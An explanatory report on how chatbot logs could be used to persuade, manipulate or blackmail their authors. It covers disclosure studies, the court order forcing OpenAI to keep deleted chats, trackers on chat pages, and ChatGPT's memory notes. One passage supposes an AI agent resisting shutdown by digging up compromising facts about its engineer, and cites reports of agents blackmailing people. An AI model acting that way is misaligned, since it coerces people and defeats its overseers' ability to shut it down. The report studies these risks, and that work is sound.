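# Chatbot conversation logs as a means of persuading, manipulating or pressuring their users

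## What a chat log holds and how it could be used on its author

A conversation log is the record of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, with dates and account data. It is usually stored on the servers of the operator, the company or other body that runs the chatbot and controls its data and instructions. Very many people now produce these logs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is one of several operators, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September.

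Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) asked readers to imagine a chatbot built to change their minds or sell them something, with access to every fear and insecurity they had confided to it. Few rules directly govern that scenario. How serious it is depends partly on what chat logs hold and partly on how much knowing a person helps in persuading them.

### What people write to chatbots

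Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to export and share their complete ChatGPT histories for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, a method called data donation. A language model labelled the 1.24 million messages the donors had written and flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. The median donor first disclosed personal information 14% of the way into the history, and people did not grow more guarded afterwards. On average, 52% of the flagged messages were in the first half of a history and 48% in the second.

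| Kind of personal information | Share of flagged messages | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 108,000 |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 80,000 |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 50,000 |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% | 47,000 |
| Wealth, salary | 5.9% | 25,000 |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% | 17,000 |
| Physical health, diagnosis | 3.9% | 17,000 |
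| Religion | 3.0% | 13,000 |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 8,000 |
| Political views | 1.5% | 6,400 |
| Criminal records | 0.4% | 1,600 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.1% | 500 |

Most of this is mundane, such as people mentioning their job because they want help with a cover letter. The bottom rows are probably undercounts, since anyone whose chat history contained a serious secret had good reason not to donate it.

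Chat logs can reveal more about a person than search histories, which are themselves sensitive. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use chatbots, gives the examples of someone searching for a nearby HIV test or for how to file for bankruptcy. A search query is a few words long, so the search company has to guess the reason behind it, whereas chatbot users give the reason themselves, often at length. Someone who might once have searched for the price of a divorce lawyer now describes the marriage, says what has already failed, and objects to the chatbot's first suggestion. Such exchanges show which arguments the person accepted and which failed to persuade them, information that a search history hardly contains. People are also less guarded with chatbots. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as emotional support,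 often described telling a chatbot things they would not tell another person, because the exchange felt private and nobody was judging them.

For plain demographic facts, though, chats have little advantage over searches. Zaman and Garimella also collected the Google and YouTube histories of 212 Indian donors and had the same model guess facts about them from each source. It did better from chats on age, education and voting preference, and better from searches on gender, religion and income. The gaps were mostly small. On F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the model scored 0.78 for education from chats and 0.73 from Google searches. For income, it scored 0.56 from chats and 0.62 from Google searches. If chat logs are a new kind of hazard, it must be because they also contain users' worries and reactions to earlier answers, which this test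 left out.

### Persuasion, manipulation and leverage

In *Your AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Your Behaviour* (2026), Richard Lachman, a professor of digital media, sketches the case of a nurse who has told an employer's AI platform about poor sleep, burnout and money trouble after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and the nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them. Extended slightly, the case covers three ways of influencing someone.

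Persuasion means changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them. Suppose the chatbot tells the nurse how much the shifts pay and how much rest they would take away, and the nurse decides to take two. This is harmless persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls it rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and the evidence has to hold up when the listener examines it.

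Manipulation is influence that works by deception, concealment or exploiting a weakness, so that the person cannot weigh it properly. For example, a chatbot might wait until the end of a hospital worker's night shift to ask them to take another, bring up their overdue bills, and leave out that the hospital has instructed it to fill the rota. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also describes manipulation as often covert, with the influencer's intentions hidden. The boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence is blurry in practice, since the bills in this example are real and bear on the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of evidence on AI risks, acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate the two.

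Leverage is power over someone that comes from being able to harm them. For example, a supervisor who has read a nurse's chat log could hint that the licensing board might hear about the nurse's burnout unless the nurse covers the weekend. The supervisor doesn't need to change the nurse's beliefs for this to work. The closest term in Akbulut and colleagues is coercion, which they distinguish from manipulation because it forcibly narrows a person's options.

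### What has to go wrong

For a log to harm its author in any of these ways, five things must all be true:

1. Somebody keeps the log.
2. A party that might use it against the author can reach it.
3. That party, or a model working for it, can infer something useful from the text.
4. The party wants to use it on the author.
5. The use works better than it would have without the log.

Using a chat log against its author depends on several conditions. Removing any one of them is enough to prevent it, so remedies as different as deletion, encryption and consumer law can all help. The condition that is easiest to remove depends on who is using the log.

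The operator already holds the log and can read it, so whether it exploits the contents depends on whether it wants to and whether it would profit. Axios reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are all exploring advertising in their chatbots, which suggests a motive. But an operator could lose its users' trust, and their business, if they found out. A company that buys the operator, or buys its data out of bankruptcy, may face different incentives from the firm that the users trusted. A thief has an obvious motive but would first have to get access, which a state may be able to compel. Werdmuller (2026), in the blog commentary *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, notes that all the major vendors serve military and law-enforcement customers and asks what happens when one of those agencies wants a user's profile, meaning the stated or inferred facts about that person.

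Finally, a later model could use the logs to pursue aims of its own. For example, an AI agent trying to avoid being shut down might find something compromising about the engineer in charge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions both agents that could blackmail their targets and manipulation that helps AI systems escape human control. This is the most speculative of these uses because it requires a model with a motive that nobody intended. The model's access to the logs is less speculative, since operators already give their models notes or past chats about a user through a feature called memory.

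Pressuring the author of a chat log requires less from the log than persuading them does. If the author stated a secret outright, nobody has to infer it, and a single message can be enough. The log is plainly useful in this case because the threat can't be made without the secret. The donated histories include about 1,600 messages about criminal records, which are too few to matter to an advertiser but could be the only ones worth reading for a blackmailer.

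### Using one person's log, or everyone's

All of this has concerned profile use, which means using a person's own log to influence that person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) generally favours models that adapt to individuals, but it warns that a model that understood someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could pick the appeals most likely to overcome that person's resistance. Over a long relationship, the model could also change what the person wants while appearing only to serve those wants.

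Many people's logs can also be used to train a model to be better at influencing anyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers used 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to change people's political opinions to train a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by how far each should shift the listener's view. In later conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score, which required no earlier logs from the people it talked to.

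Those researchers asked people for their opinions before and after each conversation. Ordinary logs don't include those answers, so an operator would have to judge persuasion by something else, perhaps whether the user bought the product or kept chatting. That is a noisier signal, but a large operator has far more conversations to learn from.

The two uses call for different protection. Deleting a log protects its author from profile use, if the log is really deleted, but does almost nothing to prevent training use, because one history among tens of thousands hardly affects what a model learns. Removing names from logs (de-identification) does not prevent training use either, because a model can learn which arguments work without data identifying who heard them.

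### Do old logs gain value or lose it?

The main argument for worrying about stored logs, beyond what a chatbot can do with the current conversation, is that the models that can read a log keep improving after it is written. Someone who typed a confession in 2023 could at best judge the risk from the models of that time. If the log is kept, a much more capable model may read it later, and the author cannot go back and write more carefully.

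*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to each other and to real identities at scale, using text people had posted under older assumptions about privacy. It lists criminals and states among those who could benefit. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that existing profiling attacks rely on general-purpose models and predicts that specialized ones will do better, as has already happened with PIGEON, a model built only to work out where a photograph was taken. Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model from 2024, and say that stronger proprietary models might recover more.

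The argument has limits, because even a better model can extract only what the text contains, and people never type some of what they want to hide. A better model also can't help a thief obtain a log that the operator has deleted.

A deeper doubt is whether personal details add much to a good argument. If strong evidence persuades most people, knowing the particular listener may help little. Hackenburg and colleagues measured only a small gain from personalization, which means tailoring a message to what is known about its recipient, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on it mixed. Future models may make far better use of a profile, or they may get so good at persuading strangers that a profile matters even less. This doubt does not apply to leverage, which does not depend on argument.

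Logs also go out of date. People change jobs, pay off debts and leave the partners they complained about. In the donated histories, the five largest categories (work and education, habits, mood and personality, location, money) make up 72% of the flagged messages, and much of the information in them is out of date within a few years. An advertiser using a five-year-old log would often be relying on details that are no longer true. Other details last longer, such as a diagnosis, a conviction, a religion and probably much of a person's temperament. A secret can even become more damaging if the log's author later runs for office. Age therefore reduces a log's usefulness for tailored persuasion much more than its usefulness for blackmail.

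### How experiments measure persuasion

Researchers can test whether a log helps a persuader. In the usual design, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group gives the same ratings without that conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points, with one point equal to one step on the scale. If the people who talked to the chatbot average 58 at the end and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points. The control group matters because opinions change even without the conversation, and people do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

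To measure the effect of personal details, the experiment needs another group that discusses the same issue with the same model, but without giving it any personal information. If that group ends at 57, the details account for 1 of the 8 points.

Results often differ between studies because their control groups did different things. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their chatbots with no persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, gave the control group information cards that already favored one side. Their figures therefore measure what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, which is a harder test. They also asked participants to back their final opinion with a commitment, including one involving money, because moving a slider takes little effort.

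Relative figures can also mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues report that telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did, a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Averages hide how the change was spread across people. An average gain of 1 point could mean that everybody moved slightly, or that one person in fifty moved by 50 points while the rest stayed put. The second pattern would be much more worrying as evidence of manipulation.

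Such experiments cover persuasion and milder forms of manipulation. Researchers cannot ethically inflict real harm on volunteers, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, so evidence on leverage has to come from simulations and actual crimes.

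## The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, and who else can reach a log

The simplest protection against misuse of a log is to delete it. When a user on one of ChatGPT's consumer plans deletes a chat, it disappears from their account at once, and OpenAI erases its own copy within 30 days unless it has to keep it for legal or security reasons, according to a company statement by its chief operating officer, Lightcap's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). For more than four months in 2025, the legal exception covered almost everything consumers deleted, because a federal court in New York had ordered OpenAI to keep it.

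### The preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build their AI models, and other news organizations later joined the case. The newspapers also say that ChatGPT's answers sometimes repeat their articles word for word or nearly so. Any proof of that would be in the chat logs, and in January 2025 the newspapers complained that OpenAI was deleting them.

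Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge who settles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to order wholesale preservation, but she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users had requested these deletions and that privacy laws around the world provide for such requests. By May the company still had not said whether it would set anything aside without an order, so she issued one. Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep, from May 13 until further notice, all the output logs it would otherwise have destroyed, including chats that users had deleted and chats that privacy laws might require it to erase.

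OpenAI took the matter to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who told it in June to keep preserving the logs, as Law360 reported. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with traffic through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. Wang clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and Lightcap lists the education version, ChatGPT Edu, as exempt too. The order didn't affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never logs their traffic. Private chats were not exempt, as Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The order therefore mainly affected ordinary consumers, who are also the most likely to have written about a divorce or a diagnosis.

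OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, and Wang filed the order releasing the company on October 9. She made exceptions for logs it had already saved and accounts the Times had flagged. According to Lightcap's update of October 22, OpenAI no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but it still stores a limited set of other users' data from April to September 2025. OpenAI could therefore still have had a copy in late October of a chat that an American deleted in June. The April start probably reflects the 30-day delay, since a chat deleted in mid-April was still on OpenAI's servers when Wang ruled in May. Only a small legal and security team can open the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

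Whether OpenAI obeyed the order is in dispute. On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish the company for, among other things, allegedly deleting logs after the May 13 order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen as evidence because it had let the originals disappear. At a hearing that February, Wang had referred to "an ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". OpenAI answered the motion in August by saying that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). If the newspapers are right, OpenAI deleted some users' chats after publicly telling users that it could not. Those users had no way to tell, because a deleted chat vanishes from the account whether or not OpenAI keeps a copy.

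### Handing over 20 million conversations

The newspapers also asked to read a sample of the logs OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. They first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and settled for 20 million. OpenAI spent the autumn of 2025 retrieving and de-identifying these. It then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the newspapers' articles, but the newspapers demanded all 20 million.

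In its objection of November 24, OpenAI (2025) made a strong argument that the sample of 20 million conversations was disproportionate. The newspapers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The rest would include chats in which people drafted intimate letters, asked about their immigration status or sorted out their finances. But a sample can show how rarely ChatGPT copies an article only if it includes chats in which ChatGPT copied nothing.

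Wang had already ordered OpenAI on November 7 to produce the whole sample (OpenAI's brief dates the order to November 10). She thought the company had not shown why removing identifiers, together with existing court orders, would fail to protect its users adequately. She also pointed to a California case in which music publishers had obtained a full sample of 5 million records from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, Wang remarked that it had paid to de-identify all 20 million conversations, which would be odd if it had never meant to hand them over. She then extended the order to a second group of plaintiffs, according to a December brief by OpenAI (2025). Stein upheld her rulings on January 5, 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the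 relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

By then OpenAI had delivered a version of the sample. An AI tool had made some 19 billion redactions in that version, delivered on December 15, or over a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. A less heavily redacted version followed on January 22. In March she ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, from the period before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The case is still open. In early November 2026 the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide it without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

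The dispute also revealed details of how OpenAI stores old chats. The company keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes or compresses them. It can search compressed logs by date and a few other details, but must decompress the text to look for a phrase. OpenAI told the court that searching everything would mean decompressing billions of conversations. The newspapers say it already had search tools and a set of 78 million de-identified chats. OpenAI has acknowledged that these copies exist, but says they come from the same pool as the 20 million. Compression mainly hinders searching everyone's chats for a phrase. It does little to protect one person's history from OpenAI, since ChatGPT shows users their own old conversations whenever they ask.

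The newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright are among the least worrying readers a log could have. They have no interest in any individual user, and they received text without names, although the rest of a conversation can sometimes identify its author. A police request, by contrast, would normally concern a particular suspect, so police would know whose log they were reading. In the United States, investigators with a warrant can demand the contents of an account from the company that holds it. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days has an exception for any legal duty, whoever invokes it. The chats it still holds because of the lawsuit are closed to its product teams but can be accessed for "meeting legal obligations", which would presumably include answering a valid warrant. OpenAI could not have handed over these chats if it had deleted them on schedule.

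### What users can control, and why operators keep logs

How much say users have over a log depends on the product. Lightcap sets out OpenAI's retention terms as they stood in 2025:

| OpenAI product | Who controls retention | When OpenAI removes the text | Under the 2025 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | The user | Within 30 days of deletion | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user | Within 30 days of deletion | Yes |
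| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | The organization's administrators | Within 30 days of deletion | No |
| API, standard terms | The business customer, within limits | From OpenAI's logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API, zero data retention | Nobody, since no log exists | Never logged | No |

On the consumer plans, the 30 days start when the user deletes something. These terms set no expiry date for a chat that nobody deletes, so a confession from 2023 can still be stored. On Enterprise and Edu, the employer or university decides how long chats are kept, including any in which an employee has mentioned burnout.

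Consumers can choose separately, in their settings, whether OpenAI trains on their chats, and the company does not train on business customers' data by default. Lightcap lists no shorter retention period for people who turn training off, so opting out does not replace deleting chats. The court order did not change the training setting. If a user had opted out, OpenAI was not free to train on their deleted chats, even those the legal hold preserved.

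A temporary chat is the closest most consumers can get to using a chatbot without leaving a log. It works roughly like a browser's incognito mode. The chatbot neither uses nor adds to its memory of the user, and the chat is usually not used for training. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) looked at 20 popular chatbots and lists seven with such a mode: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen Chat and Mistral. Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek were among the 13 without one. But a temporary chat still passes through the operator's servers, and the 2025 order shows that a court can make the operator keep it until further notice.

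Operators have decent reasons for not deleting everything immediately. Many users want to return to old conversations, and a chatbot cannot remember a person's allergies without storing them. Engineers learn from real chats where a model fails. Security staff investigating a fraud ring need to see its members' earlier chats as well as today's, and a 30-day delay before deletion gives them some time to notice the fraud. European law limits how far a company can use these reasons to justify keeping data.

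Keeping logs can also help the public more than the operator, because logs are often the best evidence of what a chatbot did. The newspapers complain that OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations that might have helped their case, while searching its own API logs for the examples of copying that the Times had attached to its lawsuit. Immediate deletion stops an operator from prying into users' conversations, but it also destroys evidence that someone might need to sue over a chatbot's medical advice or prove that it manipulated its users.

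### Trackers on the chat page

Newspapers and police need legal authority to see a log, but advertising and analytics companies can get parts of it without any, because operators put those companies' code on the chat page.

In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot sites for *Penny for Your Prompts*. Twenty-five were general-purpose chatbots and 17 specialized in health, law or education. The researchers opened accounts, typed in prepared prompts and recorded what the browser sent out. An outside tracker received the title of the conversation on 21 sites and the prompt, word for word, on nine.

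Most of this seems to come from using ordinary web tools in an unsuitable place. Websites commonly embed scripts from companies such as Google and Meta to count visits and check whether advertisements work. When a visitor opens a page, the script sends the page's title and address to the company that supplied it. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot site gives each conversation its own page, with an automatic title that sums up what the user asked, so the script sends the company a summary of a private question.

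Some sites shared more than that. You.com put the entire prompt into the page's address, where Google's advertising scripts picked it up. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay a visitor's session, took the prompt from the input box before the conversation had a title. When the researchers deleted a chat on Writesonic, the page sent the chat's title to Google Analytics.

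A conversation's title reveals more to a tracking company that knows whose it is. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, as did all eight of the leaking specialized sites. On 15 sites in total, the same company received both the email address and something from the conversation, although on a few of them it would have had to match the two using clues such as the user's internet address. Many sites sent the email address as a hash, a scrambled code that looks anonymous, but the same address always produces the same code, so a company that already has the address can recognize it. One legal assistant, AI Lawyer, sent the conversation's title and the user's email together to Meta and to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One prompt that leaked from a health chatbot was about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

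These figures cover free accounts used from the eastern United States over two weeks, with all cookies accepted. People who refuse cookies or live in Europe may be less exposed. ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers that collected titles, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it. These fixes are mildly encouraging because they suggest that many operators could stop this kind of exposure quickly if they looked for it.

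Jazlan and colleagues ran a similar test with a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen of the 20 chatbots they tested sent some information to an outside company, and Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Clarity readable text from both the question and the answer. Claude sent Intercom, which supplies its customer-support widget, a page title containing a keyword from the prompt. In this test, temporary chats greatly reduced tracking on the services that offered them. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies, but Google and Meta own the two advertising networks that received the most conversation data from general-purpose chatbots in Bekos and colleagues' audit.

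Fifteen of those 20 chatbots also gave outsiders the conversation's web address or its identifier. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, found that several services let anyone with the link read the whole conversation. An address reveals little if opening it requires the user's password. The study covered the websites of nine services and the Android apps of eight. Six of the websites and three of the apps sent outside companies material such as conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with a lasting identifier for the user. *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (IMDEA Networks, 2026), which reports preliminary results from the same team, found that Grok and Perplexity sent weakly protected links to Meta's tracker and that TikTok's tracker collected the text of Grok messages. Refusing optional cookies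 helped only in some cases.

All three teams could see data leave a phone or browser, but not what the recipients did with it. An open link lets a tracking company read a conversation, but does not show that the company did so. A conversation title such as "Anxiety medication options" is enough to choose an advertisement and might embarrass somebody, but it does not show which arguments the person found convincing. Session replays and open links are the more serious finding for tailored persuasion because they can expose the conversation itself.

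Outsiders can obtain chat data even if the operator does not sell its logs. Several sites in Bekos and colleagues' audit had privacy notices promising not to sell user data or share it for targeted advertising, while advertising and analytics scripts on the same sites collected titles or prompts. The promises may have been sincere if the people who wrote them did not know what the scripts collected. Users have brought class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over such trackers. Bekos and colleagues also cite a report of malicious browser extensions that copied conversations from ten AI platforms. These extensions take the text from the user's screen, so neither the operator's retention policy nor a later deletion can prevent the copying.

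## What ChatGPT's memory writes down about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, turns users' passing remarks into short notes about them and brings those notes into later conversations. Anyone who wanted to use a chat log against its author would first have to find the parts that matter, because most of the log would be of little use to them. The memory feature already does some of that sorting.

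### How a remark becomes a note

A language model works only from its training and the text it is given, which includes the current conversation and the operator's instructions. ChatGPT's original memory adds notes about the user to that text. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the instructions for this feature, under which the model can send anything worth remembering to a tool called "bio". The note is then included in the text the model receives in future conversations.

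*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who types "I prefer work life balance" without asking ChatGPT to remember it. ChatGPT replies that it will keep this in mind and sends its memory tool a note, "User prefers work-life balance". The app adds the note to a list and tells the user that it has updated the saved memory. If the user asked about a job offer months later without mentioning working hours, ChatGPT could still draw on the note.

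### Recovering 2,050 notes

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT saves about real people. They used data donated under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data was collected. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the team recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and paid them $5 each for their conversations. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Dash and colleagues' memory audit covers 80 of these donors.

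The exports record ChatGPT's calls to its tools as well as the visible messages. The researchers searched for the bio tool's confirmation, "model set context updated". Each confirmation links to the message before it, so they could trace it back to the note ChatGPT had sent to the tool, and then to the user's message that had prompted the note. They found 2,050 notes from 1,058 conversations. Of the 80 donors, 65 had notes, about 32 each on average.

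### What the notes contain

The researchers found no user request behind 96% of the notes ChatGPT saved. They searched users' messages for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and matched only 84 notes to a request. The terms they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have to have missed a great many for users to have requested most of the notes. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

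About half the notes (52%) contain psychological information, meaning something about what the user wants, feels, believes or intends. One reads, "User finds that marijuana helps them slow down and not rush through tasks." Another records that a user sometimes feels lonely despite having friends and family. Most are less personal than these. Desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, appear in 73% of the psychological notes. Emotions appear in 14%, or about 150 of the 2,050 notes overall. But goals may be more useful to a persuader than moods because they last longer.

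The researchers also counted 28% of the notes as containing personal data under EU law. The true share is probably higher, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which arguably includes every note in a user's own account. The 28% is better understood as the share of notes containing a recognizable personal detail, such as a name or a fact about the user's finances or social identity.

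Seven percent of the notes contain data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Among the people who had any notes, 54% had at least one of this kind, and 35% had at least one about their health.

In January 2026, OpenAI's help page stated that the company had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues found about 144 sensitive notes (7% of 2,050) but detected only 84 requests to remember something, sensitive or not. If both counts are right, users didn't ask for at least 60 of the sensitive notes. OpenAI may not have meant to collect them, since training a model to avoid something rarely works every time. The current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, instead warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share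 it with ChatGPT".

### How far to trust the figures

The 7% is also one of the less reliable figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o model assigned the labels, and two of the researchers checked a random 100 English notes by hand. On the legal categories, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. If 7% is the true rate, those 100 notes would include about seven sensitive ones, too few to show how reliably GPT-4o recognizes them. The psychological labels are more reliable, with 93% agreement between the model and the human annotators.

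On average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared in the current conversation or in notes that ChatGPT had saved earlier. The audit reports this as 84% of the notes being "directly grounded" in what users said. But common words will match almost any long text, and the earlier notes are ChatGPT's own writing. The overlap falls to 47% when a note is compared with only the message that triggered it.

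A second, more convincing test used GPT-4o to rate whether each note followed from the user's messages and earlier notes. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Human annotators agreed with about 94% of a sample of these ratings. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have. Others stretched a remark slightly, as when someone asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The notes mostly condense what users told ChatGPT rather than infer traits they never mentioned.

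The sample is small and unusual. Fifty-eight of the 80 donors were men, nearly all lived in Europe or the United States, and all were regular users willing to share their chats for a few dollars. Regular users give ChatGPT more to write down, so the share of people with a sensitive note is probably lower among occasional users. But people with secrets are reluctant to donate their chats, which would make the sample understate the share.

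### Copying the note-taker

Dash and colleagues then tried to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking with three freely downloadable models. They either trained each model further on about 87 examples from five users or showed it ten examples, then asked it to write the note ChatGPT would have written. Two of the researchers judged roughly 80% of the best model's notes highly similar to ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT had saved a note for about one in eleven of the prompts in these conversations. When the researchers ran their imitators on the remaining prompts too, the share of notes containing personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. They also measured how much ChatGPT's notes and the imitators' notes added to each other, by averaging the similarity between each note in one set and its closest match in the other, then subtracting that average from one. The imitators' notes added about 0.46 to ChatGPT's,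 while ChatGPT's added about 0.1 to theirs. Some of the extra material must be trivial, since the imitators wrote a note for every prompt.

Anyone who obtains a log, including by theft or seizure, can produce notes like ChatGPT's, and more of them, without access to OpenAI's memory system. The imitators needed between 130 and 390 milliseconds per prompt, so one of them could process all 23,000 prompts in under three hours.

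The researchers used the same models to build a defense called Attribution Shield. It warns users about what a message might reveal and suggests a version that leaves the user out. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study about ChatGPT's memory, found that some users already share less or anonymize what they share on their own.

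On about 36 test messages, GPT-4o judged the reworded version less revealing than the original in 94% of cases for the models with extra training and in 100% for those that had only seen examples. The researchers' own ratings were similar, and they thought that about nine in ten rewordings still got a useful answer. But a rewording counted as less revealing even if the difference was slight, and the researchers did not report testing whether ChatGPT still saved a note when sent the new versions. The method also works poorly when the answer depends on personal details, as when one donor gave her age, symptoms and blood-sugar result to find out whether she might have diabetes.

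### From saved notes to a running summary

The audit covered only notes saved with the bio tool, but since April 2025 ChatGPT has also been able to draw on past chats directly. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) got the chatbot to print the summary of his history that it was adding to new conversations. The summary included his town, his cooking experiments and his fondness for pelicans. It also noted that he "frequently cross-validates information" and tends to ask for alternative sources, which would be useful to a persuader because it indicates which claims he is likely to check. Willison found the summary mostly sensible but disliked losing control over what went into his chats. For example, when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign with the name of his town.

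OpenAI made this kind of memory the main one in June 2026, starting with paying users in the United States. *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines many conversations into a continually updated picture of the user. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. The 2,050 notes therefore come from an older system, which is still available as an option, and probably understate what ChatGPT can now recall about its heaviest users.

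The new system also updates its memories over time. After a trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a record that the user went. Users get some protection when old logs go out of date, and these updates remove part of it. The updating is still unreliable. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, accuracy on staying current in OpenAI's own tests rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8%.

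Memory can make ChatGPT's answers more useful. In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it recommends a flash trigger that fits the user's camera housing. It can also suggest vegetarian meals without a reminder, or plan a trip around someone's dislike of crowded restaurants. These benefits mostly come from mundane facts. A note about loneliness or fear of failure could improve some personal advice, but a manipulator would also want it. Separate experiments are needed to test whether memory makes an assistant more persuasive.

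### What users can see and delete

Users can open and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, or ask the chatbot directly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began listing sources under personalized answers in May, so that users can trace a detail to the chat or note it came from. The summary can omit details, and the list of sources may not include everything that shaped an answer. Under the old system, users could at least read every saved note.

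Deletion is more complicated, because the same fact can be in several places:

| What the user does | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a saved note | ChatGPT stops using the note | The original chat, and possibly a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the user's history | Any separate note saved from it |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT brings the subject up less | The original chat, file or email |
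| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and saved notes |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | OpenAI deletes the remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
| Locks a chat | The app hides it from normal history and search | Whatever ChatGPT remembered before the lock |

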